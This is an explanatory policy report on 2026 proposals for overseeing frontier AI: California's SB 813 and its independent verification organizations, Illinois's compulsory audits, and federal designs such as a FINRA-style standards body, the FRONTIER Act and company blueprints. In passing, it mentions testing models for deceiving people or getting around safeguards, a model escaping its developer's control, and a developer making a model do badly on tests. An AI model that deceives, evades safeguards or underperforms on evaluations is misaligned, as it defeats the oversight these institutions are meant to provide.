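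Consumer groups objected to McNerney's proposal to protect certified companies from lawsuits, but without that protection companies had less reason to join a voluntary system. TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the new version lacked "clear incentives". The Senate passed the new version on 27 January by 31 votes to 7.

### Seven seats

McNerney revised the plan for the commission on 16 June. The commission would have seven members with four-year terms and start work by July 2027 within the Business and Consumer Services Agency, a new state agency for consumer protection. After a hearing on 1 July, he changed who would fill three of the seats. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes both versions.

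| Seat | Who filled it in June | Who filled it in July |
|---|---|---|
| AI business with more than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
| AI business with fewer than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
| Academic expert on AI safety | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers' interests | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
| Accounting profession | President of the state accountancy board, or a delegate | Governor, choosing a practising accountant |
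| Attorney General, or a delegate | Held by virtue of office | Held by virtue of office |

The January text barred anyone employed by an AI company from serving, but the June text reserved two seats for such people. It also dropped January's rules on shareholdings, later employment and removal, and set no limit on reappointment. California's general conflict-of-interest laws would presumably still have applied. Business members would have brought knowledge that outsiders lack, but they would also have helped write the standards for assessing their own products. The commission's accountant would also have come from a profession that could sell the audits.

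The commission's main task was now to write a minimum compliance standard, for testing whether an AI system met the requirements of California law, and an advanced safety standard, for testing whether it went substantially beyond them and followed the best current practice. An ordinary auditor could check a hiring program against the minimum standard, for example, while an IVO would specialize in the advanced one. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, liked this division because a commission could update technical standards more easily than a legislature could amend a statute.

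### Three objections

Encode, an AI safety campaign group, objected that the governor had too much control over the membership and asked for the legislature to appoint a meaningful share of the members. McNerney agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each, but the same amendments also let the governor choose the accountant. The governor's share therefore fell from five seats to four, which was still a majority.

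The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could judge standards for fields as different as health care, finance and transport. It preferred established standards organizations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The Chamber seems right about the members, but few regulators expect their members to do the technical work. The committee's staff suggested giving the commission more employees, or having working groups draft standards for the members to approve. The June text already required working groups, and McNerney added a duty to follow existing professional standards where practicable.

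The Chamber also asked what procedure the commission would follow and what legal force its standards would have. California agencies normally make regulations under the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires them to publish a draft and consider comments, and lets courts review the result. The bill did not make clear whether the commission had to follow the Act. The committee suggested that McNerney tie the standards to the Act, but the amended text didn't mention it. Without the Act's procedure, the commission could have adopted standards faster, but companies and the public would have had fewer ways to challenge them.

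### Why the commission disappeared

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 3 on 13 August, with the commission still in it. McNerney's amendments of 24 August removed the commission and the two levels of standard, and moved the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. The governor appoints that agency's secretary and can dismiss them at will, so the agency is not an independent commission.

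The final Senate analysis reports only that the Assembly's amendments "recast the responsibilities" of the agency and the IVOs. McNerney's statement when Newsom signed the bill doesn't mention a commission either. Cost is the most likely reason the commission was dropped. The Appropriations Committee had estimated that the commission and its agency would have unknown ongoing costs, probably in the tens of millions of dollars. The money would pay for outside experts to turn the working groups' advice into standards, for new staff and offices, and for putting each standard through the process required by the Administrative Procedure Act. Much of this spending would have addressed the Chamber's objections about expertise and procedure, so those objections made the commission harder to defend on cost, whether or not they changed any votes.

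Overlap with Assembly Bill 1709, which would have created an e-Safety Advisory Commission, may also have mattered. From June, SB 813 provided for that commission to take over the work if both bills passed. But the August text gave the work to neither commission, so avoiding duplication cannot be the whole explanation.

The legislature had little time to discuss the change. The Assembly suspended one of its rules to allow the amendments of 24 August, amended the bill again two days later and passed it on 30 August by 67 votes to 6. The Senate accepted the new text the same day with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Seven senators had opposed the January version. The bill evidently lost no support when the commission was removed, and probably gained some.

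In 2024, Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required safeguards from developers of powerful models and created a state entity to oversee them. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

### What the new law does

The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements and its criteria for IVOs, but the law sets no date for designating the first one. The agency must consider existing standards when it writes the criteria, and applicants must describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must also decide how to suspend or remove an IVO, for example after misleading reports, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

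Under the final law, an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than twelve months after its designation. The report covers the IVO's methods and any relevant changes to its funding or governance. It doesn't have to include anything about the models the IVO has assessed, so the legislature could receive every required report without learning whether any model had failed. The January version would have required IVOs to report on models' capabilities and risks, the combined results of their assessments, and whether companies had made the corrections the IVOs prescribed.

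The law also gives IVOs no right of access to a developer's models, documents or staff, so they must negotiate access with each developer, which can refuse. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and flexible and expects it to help ensure that AI remains safe and beneficial. It could do so if developers choose to take part and publish what the IVOs find.

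A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors. Newsom signed both laws on the same day, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) presents them as parts of one framework. According to CIO Dive, the registry includes standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, also chaired the committee that amended SB 813 in July. For two months, SB 813 could have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the final text drops that condition.

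Anthropic, which supported SB 813, said that an audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, while an IVO has the expertise to test an advanced model directly. An auditor might confirm that a developer tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge and kept proper records, but an IVO could run its own tests and find that the developer's were too easy.

The hurried final text blurs this distinction. It defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits internal controls, but a later clause lets an organization become an IVO without auditing legal compliance. The agency will probably have to clarify this in its criteria.

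### Who pays the auditor

The 24 August version of the bill defined an IVO as an organization with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. Two days later, McNerney removed the ban on financial dependence. Under the amended bill, an IVO may accept payment from the company at reasonable market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result of the assessment. It must still have no operational or management dependence on the company. The Assembly's analysis of the amended bill nevertheless described IVOs as "financially independent".

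The change had a practical reason, because a ban on financial dependence might have excluded any organization that charged developers for its work, and the bill provided no public money to replace those fees. The market for AI audits is also small, and business groups had described it to the legislature as almost non-existent, so a very strict rule could have left the state with no one to designate.

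The ban on results-based fees stops developers from paying more for a favorable report, but auditors still have to think about the next contract. Suppose a developer pays an IVO $1 million a year. As the law requires, the IVO earns the same amount whether its report is harsh or mild. But if the developer responds to a harsh report by hiring a more lenient IVO, the first one loses $1 million for every year it would have kept the contract. That risk can affect the report even if neither company mentions it.

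Bauer-Kahan has heard such worries from evaluators themselves. She said they felt they had to be careful because "we want them to let us back in", according to *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a story by the non-profit newsroom CalMatters in Lost Coast Outpost. She asked what they were leaving unsaid to keep their access and contracts. Paying evaluators from public funds would address only part of this concern, because it also involves access.

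In June 2026 Anthropic suggested government funding or a shared fund, so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer. It also proposed that evaluators be free to publish concerns about how a developer behaved during the review. Without a new law, California's agency could take the more modest step of limiting the share of an IVO's income that comes from one client, since it must consider how an IVO manages conflicts of interest. But in a market with only a few frontier developers, even a limit of one third would be hard to meet.

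### What an audit is worth in court

The final law gives audits far less legal weight than the first version gave certificates. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The developer can cite the audit, and the injured person can respond that it was careless, that it tested for the wrong danger, or that the developer ignored its findings. The judge or jury decides how much the audit matters. Failing to follow one of the standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

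The new clause mostly confirms what courts could already do. In 2025 the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people in court, pointed out that judges and juries could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards. The clause also appears to allow audit evidence that hurts a developer as well as evidence that helps it, because the law does not limit the evidence to audits that went well. A developer that expects bad results may therefore prefer not to commission an audit.

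The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the final bill partly because of this clause. It argued that courts would not know which "identified standards" counted, and that everyone could come to expect voluntary audits. The first complaint is fair, because the agency no longer writes its own standards and the law doesn't explain how it will identify others. It is also uncertain whether an IVO's technical test of a model would count as an audit under the clause. Many supporters of the law would welcome audits becoming expected.

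### Illinois makes audits compulsory

California legislators have tried several times to require audits. An early version of SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large frontier developers publish their safety frameworks, would have made them hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed, and removed similar ones from bills on chatbots and health care. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who could conduct an audit and what standards they should use. SB 813 and AB 1405 are an attempt to settle those questions first.

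Illinois's legislature took the other route when it passed SB 315 in May 2026. By July, Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. The bill covers developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like California's SB 53, it requires them to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but it also requires them to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply.

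The Illinois auditor has access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor's report must explain whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any important departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can read the report, and the public can read a high-level summary on the developer's website. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the bill, which makes the audits compulsory.

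Illinois would therefore get information about particular companies that California's law doesn't entitle California to. But the Illinois audit measures compliance, and a developer could comply fully with a plan that sets its safety thresholds too low. The developer also hires the auditor, so the problem of repeat business remains. California's criteria could help with that problem if Illinois developers chose auditors that California had designated. A federal draft bill would combine the two approaches by licensing IVOs and making large developers use them.

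California may still add requirements. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether evaluators should work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she expects the new laws to be the first step towards more required audits.

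### The public's part

Ordinary Californians have almost no direct part in the final scheme. The agency must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety. It must also consult "as appropriate" with any of a long list of groups, including consumer, labour and civil society organizations and companies that develop or use AI. The wording appears to let the agency choose which groups to consult.

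All the members of the deleted commission would have come from organizations, professions or public office, so it would not have been a citizens' body either. But it would have had one seat for civil society and another for workers' interests, whose holders could have voted on every standard, while in a working group the same people can only advise. The January version also required the commission to invite public comment on its findings, and that requirement was deleted too.

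The law mostly limits the public to reading what the agency and IVOs disclose. The agency must publish its criteria and report the working groups' findings to the legislature. IVOs may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from their annual reports, but they must describe and justify what they remove. The law creates no procedure for a resident to complain about an IVO, request an assessment of a particular system or get an answer from the agency. Voters can still pressure the governor and legislators, who can change the law.

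A spring 2026 survey by Carnegie Endowment California found that about three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced AI models. This doesn't show who they think should do the testing or how much risk they would accept. The January version would have let IVOs propose the acceptable level of risk, but the final law leaves the question open. The working groups can include non-specialists, so the agency could invite randomly selected residents to consider what level of risk is acceptable before 2028 without asking the legislature for new powers.

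## Proposals for a federal AI safety body in the United States

Congress has not given any federal agency the job of testing AI models before companies release them. The closest equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Between June and November 2026, AI executives, members of Congress and White House officials all proposed stronger federal oversight. Most of their proposals would eventually compel developers to take part, whereas California's new law relies on them to volunteer. As of 5 December, Congress had passed none of the federal proposals.

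Meanwhile, the government was improvising its own controls on new models. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to find and exploit security flaws. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release (AI Central, *Free to Build*). But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). OpenAI also changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive. Officials were using powers that Congress had written for other purposes, and the companies had no set procedure for challenging them. This gave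 the companies their own reasons to want a regulator with written rules.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known design on 14 July. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerages. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, meaning its industry pays for it and a public agency supervises it. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules, watches daily trading for manipulation, licenses people who sell securities and resolves disputes.

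FINRA works because brokerages can't ignore it. A firm that deals with the public generally has to join, pay fees and hand over records on request. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises financial markets, reviews FINRA's proposed rules and can reject them. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. A disciplined firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

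The AI version would start with much less power. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers of frontier models at first share them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed serious enough.

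Industry would provide most of the money, because computing power and skilled testers are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis does not say who would appoint them or who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory. Until the tests became compulsory, the body would need the goodwill of the developers who would later have to pass them.

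Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. According to the report, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the plan would create an independent regulator that reported to the SEC, with Wall Street and the AI industry jointly setting safety standards. Officials had not settled how to fund the regulator, what it would test, or what part the SEC would play. The SEC is an odd choice because its expertise is in protecting investors, and it has no particular knowledge of biological weapons or of whether a model might escape its developer's control.

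### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted the government to oversee private auditors instead. Their Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. It would move CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no regulatory powers, and authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. CAISI would license IVOs, which would regularly assess how well frontier developers were reducing catastrophic risks.

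Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, mainly because it would let the government write detailed rules. Illinois's audit legislation, by contrast, calls for auditors with "demonstrated competence" but gives no agency explicit authority to define that. Like the legislative staff in California, Bullock expects auditors who compete for developers' fees to become lenient. The federal draft would require CAISI to set rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and funding, and would allow it to revoke an auditor's licence.

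He also found a serious gap in enforcement. CAISI could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but it was unclear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's safeguards inadequate, so a developer might be able to pay for a damning report and carry on. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix this. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting Obernolte and Trahan's legislation, describes a stronger arrangement in which a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a release that an IVO considered too dangerous. A judge would make the final decision, which would protect developers from a careless auditor but could take time.

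Bullock nevertheless opposed passing the draft as it stood because, for three years, it would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. No earlier statute uses that phrase, so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. If it covered only California, New York and Illinois's laws on catastrophic risk, Congress would be replacing them with something stronger. A broader reading would also remove other state rules without replacing them.

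On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, two from each party, introduced the part of the draft on frontier AI as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this was only seven weeks after the draft appeared. In this version, an Under Secretary of Commerce would write the rules, license the IVOs and evaluate reports of safety incidents, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). State attorneys general could ask to receive those reports too. Large developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but only the very largest would have to hire an IVO.

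The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That would take about 46 days on 25,000 chips, each running at a steady 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an advanced AI chip. Officials can measure computing power before training ends, so a developer would know early whether the law applied to it. But the threshold measures computing power rather than danger, and a developer that found a more efficient method could build an equally capable model below it. Hassabis would avoid this by defining frontier models by their test scores, although a developer might then have a reason to make a model do badly on the tests. The FRONTIER Act lets officials adjust the threshold by rule.

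### OpenAI and Anthropic on the power to block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) argues that democratic governments should make the rules for frontier AI, not private companies acting alone. Its plan would make CAISI permanent, with funding from Congress and a director who reports to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet member. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not stop the release. The developer would publish the findings and explain what it had done about them.

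If CAISI missed its legal deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI has a fair point that a company should not have to wait indefinitely for an overworked office. But Congress or a president could then stop the evaluations by underfunding CAISI, without repealing the law. A rule that extended the deadline once, with public reasons, would make it harder to stall releases or to prevent evaluations this way.

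OpenAI's plan provides stronger oversight of what happens inside companies. CAISI-certified organizations would periodically assess developers above a certain level of capability. They would examine powerful models in internal use, the security of unreleased models and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do an increasing share of the work of building their successors. Testing only before release would miss a dangerous model that the company never intended to sell.

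Eight days later, in June, Anthropic proposed a different framework that borrowed from aviation safety and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, according to Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed on a body that could limit access to dangerous systems. They may have agreed on less than this implies, because OpenAI had rejected a power to block releases in its blueprint a month earlier.

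Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training as well as releases. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause because he considers it infeasible and believes authoritarian states must not get ahead.

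The table compares the designs for an institution. Amodei's November outline has no row because it sets out principles for a law.

| Design | Who runs it | Who pays | Access to models | What it could forbid | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A board that includes independent experts | Mostly the industry | Voluntary at first | Later, US release of a model that fails | A federal overseer |
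| White House plan, as reported in July | A new regulator under the SEC | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably the SEC |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI | Congress pays CAISI, and developers hire the IVOs | IVOs can get relevant records | Failing to hire an IVO or give it access | Courts, and the president |
| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Developers hire the IVOs | Ongoing IVO assessments of the largest developers | Breaches of the duties to publish, report and hire IVOs | Courts, and the president |
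| OpenAI's blueprint | The director of CAISI | Congress | Compulsory before release | No releases | The developer, which can release anyway |

### How well the FINRA comparison holds up

A week after Bloomberg's report, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined the FINRA idea in detail in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Duffy directs an AI programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They think a body inspired by FINRA could be a reasonable answer, but they identify five problems that its designers would have to solve.

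A standards body funded by AI companies has been compared to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A company that sells a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates the bond. Agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages, and the public lost trust in the agencies when those securities failed. FINRA tries to avoid such conflicts of interest by having more public members than industry members on its board. But public members can also acquire conflicts, and the board may gradually focus less on the public's priorities.

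The comparison with credit rating agencies fits competing IVOs better than it fits Hassabis's plan. A bond issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, and a developer can do the same with auditors. It couldn't switch if a single standards body tested every frontier model and charged compulsory fees. That body would still depend on a small number of payers. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk angering almost any of them. If four AI developers each paid a quarter of the budget and one withheld its share, as it would be free to do during the voluntary stage, the body might have to dismiss staff.

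**National security.** Unlike a FINRA inspection, a test of a frontier model might uncover secrets that a foreign government could use as weapons, such as a new way to attack power stations. A body with early access to every leading model would also be an obvious target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues fear that it could turn into an arm of the intelligence services without their legal protections, and equally that officials might avoid this by leaving dangerous abilities untested. They propose deciding from the start which results the public sees, which only the developer sees, and which the government classifies, because secrecy tends to expand when nobody has defined its limits.

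**Legitimacy.** Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allied governments would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. They also expect the public to distrust a body that tests for the dangers that companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect money for assessing effects on people's rights. FINRA needs such measures less because investors mostly want the same thing from it, which is not to be cheated. People disagree far more about what they want from AI, and none of the five designs in the table gives ordinary residents a defined role in settling those disagreements.

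Developers currently decide which models outsiders can test, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. FINRA doesn't have to negotiate for access, because it can punish members that withhold records. The body Hassabis proposes would not have this power in its first stage. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose multi-year agreements that cover both funding and access, including access to models a company uses only internally, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either.

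Hiring may be harder to fix. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, where pay is much higher. Nguyen and colleagues suggest offering scholarships in return for public service and adopting rules to stop evaluators from treating the job as a step towards working for a developer. Such rules would help keep evaluators independent, but they might discourage some of the few qualified people.

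There is no settled way to measure whether a frontier model is safe, whereas FINRA has a clear standard for checking whether a brokerage kept clients' money separate from its own. Safety tests become outdated as models improve, results often come without an estimate of uncertainty, and a developer may change a model after it has passed. Hassabis proposes updating the tests, perhaps every quarter, and keeping some of them secret from developers. That would help with outdated tests but less with models that change after release.

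The Washington Examiner article argues that because the right tests don't exist yet, the government should license several private IVOs to develop them instead of relying on CAISI alone. Competition could well produce better methods, but a developer could also pick whichever untried method made its model look safest, and the government would struggle to tell a better test from an easier one. Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a developer's safety process and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model, and openly describing early results as provisional.

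### Separating the standards from the money

Their main remedy is to divide the work of a single FINRA-style body among separate institutions with separate funding:

- Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested".
- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organization that runs AI benchmarks.
- Public interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. One pairing might be RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, with its expertise in civil rights.

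Under this arrangement, a developer that disliked a standard couldn't threaten the budget of the people who wrote it. Evaluators could also use the shared tools to check each other's results. The arrangement is a better protection than adding public members to a board, because it doesn't rely on those members to resist pressure from whoever pays the salaries.

The proposal by Nguyen and colleagues would not completely remove the industry's influence. Whoever builds the tools affects what evaluators can easily measure, and companies have little reason to pay for a tool that measures, say, job losses. Nguyen and colleagues are also less clear about who would pay the evaluators than about who would pay for the standards. If developers' multi-year commitments covered the evaluators' salaries, the evaluators would still depend on developers for money, though less so under a long contract. The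 Great American AI Act is fairly close to their division of work, since a publicly funded office would write the rules and private organizations would do the assessments. Its weak point is that developers would choose their own assessors.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for each design

The Supreme Court's June ruling on the Federal Trade Commission makes it much harder for Congress to create any independent federal regulator. The case began when Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The law that created the commission let a president remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such commissioners from dismissal, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* reports.

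Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The Court relied on a debate in the First Congress in 1789 and on its decision in *Myers v. United States*, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter*. In 1935 the justices had made an exception because they thought the Federal Trade Commission exercised no part of the executive power. HR Law Watch's *Supreme Court Affirms Presidential Power to Fire Executive Agency Officials at Will* (2026) notes that the new majority considered that exception to have almost no force already.

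Roberts accepted that some offices have no executive power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes that ruling as narrow, based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. An AI regulator could try to claim the Federal Reserve's special status, but it would lack the history and banking functions that make the Federal Reserve distinct.

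A private body like FINRA is the most likely to fall outside the ruling, because the president does not appoint its board. Its independence would still be limited, since the SEC would supervise it under the White House plan and the president could probably now dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will. Courts also restrict what a private body can do without government review. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI standards body that wanted to keep a model off the market would probably need a federal agency to confirm the decision, and the president could influence that agency.

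Whether the AI body's directors are protected from dismissal could also depend on who appoints them. The SEC appoints the members of the board that oversees company auditors, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down their extra protection from dismissal even though the law calls the board a private corporation. If Congress let the president or a federal agency choose the AI body's directors, calling the body private might not protect them. Directors chosen by the industry would be better protected from the president, but the industry could capture the body more easily.

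The ruling makes little difference to the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act or OpenAI's blueprint, because all three would place the regulator in or near a government department that the president already controls. The quality of oversight would therefore depend heavily on who was in office. Bullock says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety concerns. Bullock would still support passing a suitably amended law, because a later official could use its powers when the danger became more obvious.

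The main worry about Anthropic's proposals is that a president could use the power to block training or a release too often or for the wrong reasons. An official who holds that power plainly exercises executive power. A president could order the official to delay a company he disliked or approve one he favoured, and dismiss the official for refusing. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring published technical reasons for every decision and giving companies a quick appeal to a court. Developers had neither when officials acted against Fable 5. Courts are less useful if the government wrongly allows a dangerous model, because residents would often struggle to show they had a right to sue.

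### Commissions that would only advise

Some members of Congress and outside experts want a commission to study AI, either before a regulator is set up or alongside one. The commission would have no power over developers. That would make it easier to create and probably easier to protect from the president, but it couldn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026), a former adviser to the US Commerce Secretary, calls on Congress to create a temporary commission on AI risk. Its members would include congressional leaders, former officials, AI developers and other companies, public interest representatives and independent experts. The commission would consider what the government should do and what abilities it needs, what developers and users of AI should be responsible for, how they and the government should share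 information, and which international agreements are most urgent. It would deliver a first report within six months.

Baird's main precedent is the response to the terrorist attacks of September 2001. A task force at the Markle Foundation, which she then led, spent six months working out how intelligence agencies could share information more freely. Agencies began to adopt its ideas, and the official commission on the attacks later included them in findings that became law. The example shows that a temporary body can work quickly and have lasting influence. But the task force began after the attacks, when both parties wanted to act, whereas legislators disagree about how serious the risks of AI are. A commission could give them an excuse to put off a decision. Baird partly guards against this by asking for some measures immediately, including independent reviewers inside companies and a government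 safety review.

In July 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, introduced the Human Dignity and Emerging Technologies Act, which would create a commission on the ethics of AI and other new technologies. States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) reports that the commission's 17 experts, from fields such as philosophy, religion, civil rights and medicine, would hold public hearings and advise Congress. The president, congressional leaders and relevant committees would appoint them. The commission would have $2 million a year, a fiftieth of what the Great American AI Act would authorize for CAISI, and would close in 2032 so that Congress could decide whether to continue it.

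Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, supports the commission but would add AI developers, because the members need to understand the technology. Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that the commission's focus on bioethics leaves out job losses, deepfakes and data centres, which worry many Americans more. He also feared that the commission could become partisan while one party controlled the whole government.

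The experts on the Cruz–Warnock commission could say what duties a doctor has to a patient when using AI to help with a diagnosis, and Baird's commission could draft a law. Neither commission would be a sample of the public, though other people could at least speak at the hearings.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the elections of 3 November and will take control in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans and that Democratic leaders have joined calls to pass a bill. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

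The White House had moved away from a FINRA-style regulator. Officials circulated a draft executive order to create one, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

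The administration also has a framework for reviewing models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Secret rules may be worse than either alternative, because companies can't contest them properly and the public can't judge whether they are strict enough. In July, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped his standards body would be working before the end of the year, but no such body appears to have started work.

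The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August one of its Democratic sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session in September to amend the bill and hoped to add rules on containing models. No committee vote on it seems to have followed. A House committee did approve a separate bill by Obernolte in June that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Both bills, and the Cruz–Warnock bill, will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Cruz will also lose the chair of the committee that has his bill, although divided government makes a one-party commission less likely.

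Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor Amodei's outline has become law. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have had a chilly reception outside his company. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with embedded evaluators, but it can end that arrangement, and its competitors don't have to adopt it. Baird's commission could still be useful to the new Congress, but if legislators created it in January, its first report would not arrive until July.

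## Proposals for a global citizens' assembly on AI

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly drawn from the whole world and independent of companies and governments. The proposal responds to a common argument against slowing AI development, that a US federal law could make American developers slow down but would not bind developers in China. Landemore is the theorist who would let bodies chosen by lottery make law, and Tang was Taiwan's digital minister during its assembly on AI.

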